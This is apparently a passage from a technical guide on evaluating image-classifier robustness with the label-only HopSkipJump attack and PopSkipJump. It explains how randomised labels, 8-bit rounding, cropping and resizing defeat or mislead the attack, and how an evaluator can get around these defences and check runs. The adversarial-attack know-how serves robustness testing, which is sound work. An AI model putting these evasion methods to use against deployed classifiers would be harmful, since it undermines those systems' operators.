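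If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the 18 queries of a CIFAR-10 search contain at least one error 60% of the time. Later errors move the result less, but most still ruin the next batch of probes. With the paper's settings, a typical probe moves towards or away from the boundary by only about 6 millionths of the current distance. A wrong answer at the tenth query can leave the point up to 170 times that far from the boundary. Nearly all the probes then fall on one side, and the few labels that differ are mostly errors.

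If the search ends on the wrong side of the boundary, no short step from there reaches an adversarial point, so the attack may keep halving the step size until a wrong label happens to stop it. Holistic AI's code sets no limit on this loop, and a run that hangs at this stage is a sign of inconsistent labels.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested region-based classification on MNIST. This defence classifies random points from a small cube around the input and returns the majority label. Uncertain labels near the boundary made HopSkipJump unstable, so Chen and colleagues raised the search tolerance θ to 0.01. An L2 search then takes 7 queries instead of 15 and skips those closest to the boundary. If their code calculated the probe radius from θ, as Holistic AI's does, the change also made the probes much longer.

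With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82% of images within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a gradient-based attack designed for randomised defences. But this was a mild test, because a majority vote makes most labels consistent and the remaining uncertainty lies close to the boundary.

### How PopSkipJump handles random labels

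*PopSkipJump* replaces the binary search with one that can recover from a wrong answer. It assumes that the probability of the correct label rises along the line towards x* in an S-shaped curve with three unknowns: the position of its centre, its steepness, and a constant rate of wrong labels. The search starts by treating every combination of these values on a grid as equally likely. It queries the point whose answer should give the most information about the three values, then updates the probabilities. A wrong answer lowers the probability assigned to the true position but doesn't rule it out.

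The method then chooses the number of probes. It calculates the alignment C that HopSkipJump would expect from its usual batch on a noise-free classifier, and uses

n ≈ (C² / (1 − C²)) · (d − 1) / α²

probes to reach the same alignment. Here α measures how strongly the labels depend on movement along the normal. It is √(2/π) for noise-free labels at the boundary, and it shrinks when labels are random or the point is off the boundary. Every ten queries or so, the search recalculates n, and it stops when ten more search queries would change n by no more than ten.

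PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes than HopSkipJump, with a radius of √d/100 times the current distance. This matters most when a defence adds noise to the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value and a typical probe moves a distance τ along the normal, then for a flat boundary the attack needs 1 + (σ/τ)² times as many probes as it would without noise. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 1, with σ = 0.02, the factor is about 12 million for HopSkipJump's published radius and 5 for PopSkipJump's.

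The developers tested both attacks on 500 MNIST images with a classifier that replaced a fixed share of its labels with random wrong ones. The table shows each attack's median distance as a multiple of its own distance without wrong labels:

| Attack | 5% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels | Median queries at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 6.0 | 13,100 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | 1.3 | 2.2 | 40,800 |
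| Boundary Attack | 34 | 34 | 27,600 |
| PopSkipJump | 1.05 | 1.08 | 17,900 |

An attacker could not measure these distances, because the developers used the classifier's true scores to move each result along its line from x* to the real boundary. Without this correction, the distances would often have been too small, because a random label always makes a correctly classified digit look adversarial, but only one in nine makes an adversarial digit look correctly classified.

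PopSkipJump performed similarly against dropout, added input noise, and random cropping and resizing. After 32 iterations, its perturbations were close in size to those HopSkipJump found on the same networks without randomness. PopSkipJump's developers conclude that randomised defences like these add almost no robustness against label-only attacks, although one attack may take a million queries when the noise is high.

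Later evidence is less one-sided. In *Closing the Gap*, Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023) call PopSkipJump the strongest known black-box attack on randomised classifiers. They report that input noise with σ = 0.07 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack by almost 13%, but lowered accuracy without an attack by almost 30%. The two groups measured different things, and a defence can make an attack with limited queries fail more often without moving the boundary. PopSkipJump's developers also argue that accuracy under attack is a poor way to compare noise levels, because noise changes accuracy even without an attack.

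Zimmer and colleagues propose adding noise only when the classifier's highest score is below a threshold. Most ordinary images score above it, but points near the boundary do not. Accuracy under PopSkipJump rose by up to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 2%.

An evaluator should test for this defence by querying the same boundary point repeatedly, because repeated queries of the original image would not reveal it. If 5% of labels are wrong, there is a 95% chance that the label will change at least once in 60 repeats.

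For a randomised classifier, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as adversarial. One reasonable rule is that the classifier gives a wrong label more than half the time. The evaluator can test this with fresh queries of the final image. If 60 out of 100 answers are wrong, the result is fairly secure, since a true rate of one half would produce 60 or more only about 3% of the time. If the image fails, the evaluator can move it further from x* along the same line and test again. The distance of the first image that passes is usable even if the search was unreliable.

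### Rounding to 8 bits

Rounding pixel values to 256 levels can ruin the probes as well as the saved image. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 1, a probe with the paper's radius changes a typical pixel value by about 0.000006. Rounding can erase changes more than 300 times as large.

The visible sign depends on where the rounding happens. If the current image is already in 8-bit form, every probe rounds back to it, so all the labels in the batch agree and the estimate is pure noise.

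If the attack keeps its current image in full precision and only the queries are rounded, the failure is harder to detect. The label can change only when a pixel value rounds to a different level, so the binary search stops where one value is about to do so. The probes may then split almost evenly between the two labels, which makes the attack appear to be working. But on average only about 4 of the 3,072 values change level in a probe, and the estimate describes those few values instead of the whole normal. At a distance of 0.13, the average is less than one value per probe, not counting the one that was already about to change.

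An evaluator can detect both cases by rounding the probes and counting how many values still differ from the rounded current image.

Longer probes are the obvious remedy for rounding. On CIFAR-10, a radius of about 0.22 moves a typical pixel value by one level. PopSkipJump's rule gives a radius of 0.55 at a distance of 1. PopSkipJump also reports that HopSkipJump's results on ordinary networks hardly changed as the radius varied from 1/d of the distance to the whole distance. The attack should also average the displacements that remain after rounding, since the classifier received those.

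*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) states that few attacks return whole-number pixel values, and it cites a processing step that rounds an attack's output while keeping the image adversarial and close to the original. An evaluator who uses such a step should report the distance after rounding. If the rounded image is still misclassified, it is a valid adversarial example, even if the estimates of the boundary normal were poor. If the run's probes were uninformative, a large distance is not evidence that rounding protects the classifier.

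### Cropping and resizing

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how well attacks work when a system alters images before classifying them. They attacked an ImageNet ResNet-18 and tuned each attack's settings. Without preprocessing, the mean L2 distance between the original images and HopSkipJump's untargeted adversarial images was 3.6. It rose to 4.2 when the system cropped images from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 pixels, and to 16.5 when it shrank 1,024 × 1,024 images by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest.

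The increase comes from changes to pixels that never reach the classifier. Resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side keeps about one pixel in 21. If the attack spreads its change evenly over all the original pixels, the L2 distance grows by a factor of √21, or about 4.6. Multiplying 3.6 by this factor gives 16.5, the measured value. The same calculation for cropping gives 4.1. So the classifier itself was probably no harder to fool than before.

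Sitawarin and colleagues found that neither more iterations nor extensive tuning solved the problem. An evaluator who knows the pipeline can avoid it by attacking the image at the size the network receives, then finding the smallest change to the full-sized image that gives the network the same input. For cropping, this method leaves the outer pixels unchanged, and it brought HopSkipJump's distance back to 3.6.

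Rounding cannot be handled this way because its output is not continuous. For such cases, one proposed method first sends the probes through the preprocessing step, then uses the displacements that remain afterwards. In tests of these methods, even the weakest attack that accounted for preprocessing beat every attack that did not.

When an attack ignores preprocessing such as resizing, the distance it finds is still an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation for the complete system. The distance is misleading when an evaluator compares it with the distance for the network alone and attributes the difference to the resizing.

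### Runs that never start

Holistic AI's code returns the original input unchanged if none of the random starting points is adversarial. The distance between the original and returned inputs is then zero, which lowers the average distance and makes the classifier look weak. But the classifier still labels that input correctly, so a script that measures accuracy after the attack counts the failed attack as evidence of robustness.

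Such failures may be concentrated in one class. If a classifier labels nearly all random noise "frog", noise will rarely provide a starting point for an untargeted attack on a picture of a frog, even after many draws. Starting from a real image of another class solves this, provided the classifier doesn't label that image "frog" too.

A targeted attack can also return the original input unchanged because the classifier already gave it the target label. The evaluator can distinguish this case from a failed attack by recording the classifier's label for the original input beforehand.

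Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong cause a further error. In an untargeted run, Holistic AI's code accepts any label that differs from the classifier's original prediction, even if the evaluator supplies the true labels. If the classifier labels a cat as "dog", the attack may return an image that the classifier correctly labels as "cat", which raises the accuracy measured after the attack. Removing misclassified inputs beforehand prevents this.

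If the attack can't find a starting point for an image, the result provides no information about robustness on that image. Suppose that, out of 1,000 correctly classified images, the attack finds adversarial examples within the chosen distance limit for 700, finds only more distant ones for 250, and never starts on 50. Accuracy under attack is then at most 30%, and the report should say that 5 of those 30 percentage points come from images that were never attacked.

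### Runs that stop too early

If a run has too few queries, the distance to the original image is still falling when the run stops. In the original untargeted L2 experiments, each doubling of the query budget between 5,000 and 20,000 reduced the median distance by about 40% on ImageNet but only about 6% on MNIST, where more queries would have helped little.

The remedy is a larger query budget. If that is impossible, the evaluator can report the distance as what an attacker can achieve with the number of queries used, which may be the more relevant figure for a service that limits access. Some services watch for large numbers of similar queries and may block them.

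A flat distance curve does not by itself show that a run has finished. The distance also stops falling if the probes have become uninformative or if the run is in a local minimum, which is a particular risk with targeted starts.

### Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

Chen and colleagues suggest that a classifier could hinder label-only attacks by answering "unknown" when its confidence is low. On the boundary between two ordinary classes, the two highest scores are equal, so neither can exceed one half. With any confidence threshold above one half, the classifier therefore answers "unknown" everywhere on that boundary.

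Letting a classifier answer "unknown" doesn't necessarily stop HopSkipJump, but it changes what the attack measures. Suppose a classifier gives this answer whenever its highest score is below 0.7. An untargeted run on a picture of a cat can succeed as soon as the score for "cat" falls below 0.7, because Holistic AI's code counts any new label as adversarial. The measured distance is shorter than it would be without the "unknown" label, which makes the classifier look less robust.

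Whether that result is a failure of the classifier depends on what the system does with an "unknown" image. The attack has succeeded if the system lets the image through, but the attacker may only have caused a delay if a person reviews it.

To measure confident mistakes, the evaluator can set φ to +1 only for a wrong ordinary class and to −1 for both the correct label and "unknown". The attack then follows the edge of the region where the classifier confidently gives a wrong answer. The classifier may also label random noise "unknown", so this version will often need to start from a real image. A report can give both distances, since they measure different things.

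### Checks during and after a run

If the boundary is nearly flat and the labels are consistent, between 50% and about 84% of probes should be adversarial, depending on the gap that the binary search leaves. In a batch of 100, chance alone moves this share by about 5 percentage points. Curvature can push it below 50%, especially with long probes. If the share is close to 0% or 100%, the batch contains little information.

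The probes can split evenly when the estimate is poor, as the rounding example shows. If the evaluator has the model's gradient, the best test is to calculate the estimate's alignment with it and compare the result with the flat-boundary formula, which gives 0.36 for 700 probes on CIFAR-10. A much lower value means the probes are not measuring the normal properly.

An evaluator without access to gradients can draw two independent batches at the same point and calculate the cosine between the two estimates. On a flat boundary, this cosine should be about the square of the alignment, or 0.13 here. Unrelated random directions would give 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The test does not work on ImageNet with batches of this size, because the expected cosine is hardly larger than the noise. It also misses the case where a few pixels decide every label, because both estimates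 then agree on those pixels.

A curve of distance against queries should show the distance to the closest confirmed adversarial image so far. Plotting it for individual images as well as for the median can reveal a minority of stuck runs that the median hides.

**Repeated runs.** Running the attack five times on each of 50 images shows how much the result depends on chance. If the best of the five results is usually much closer to the original image than the result of a single run, a test with one run per image overstates robustness. Holistic AI's code generates its random starting images with a separate generator that has no fixed seed, so setting NumPy's global seed repeats the probe directions but not the starting images. To reproduce a run exactly, the evaluator also has to save the starting image and supply it again.

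Running the same code and settings on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet is a useful control. Chen and colleagues measured a median untargeted L2 distance of 0.56 on theirs after 1,000 queries. Another network will give a somewhat different figure, but a median of 3 would point to a fault in the setup.

Comparing HopSkipJump with a gradient-based attack can reveal misleading gradients. It can also reveal a HopSkipJump run that has failed or stopped too early, because the gradient-based attack then finds much closer adversarial images. Where both attacks succeed on an image, the evaluator should keep the smaller distance.

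An attack with a lower success rate may still succeed on images where a stronger attack fails, so it can be useful to combine their results image by image. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images and the gradient-based attack BIM on 7.4%. From these percentages alone, the combined rate could be anywhere from 11.0%, if HopSkipJump succeeded on every image that BIM did, to 18.4%, if the two attacks succeeded on entirely different images.

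### Why the distance is only an upper bound

The distance the attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, no matter how many queries fail to find a closer adversarial image. The attack tests a limited number of points, and a closer adversarial region may lie between them. Establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no point within that distance of the original image is adversarial for the classifier.

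The upper bound holds only if the classifier labels the original correctly and gives the final image a label that counts as adversarial under the chosen definition. The classifier must return that label again on a fresh query, and the image must be in the form the system accepts. Whether the bound holds does not depend on the quality of the normal estimates, so a run with useless probes can still end with a valid adversarial image, though probably a distant one.

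The same reasoning applies to a median over many images. Since each measured distance is at least as large as the true minimum distance for that image, the median of the measured distances is at least as large as the median of the true minimum distances.

Upper bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation do not show which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose HopSkipJump finds a median perturbation of 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. The second may be more robust, or it may have a true median of 0.3 and round its inputs, which hinders the attack. Before ranking them, the evaluator needs evidence that the attack worked about equally well on both.
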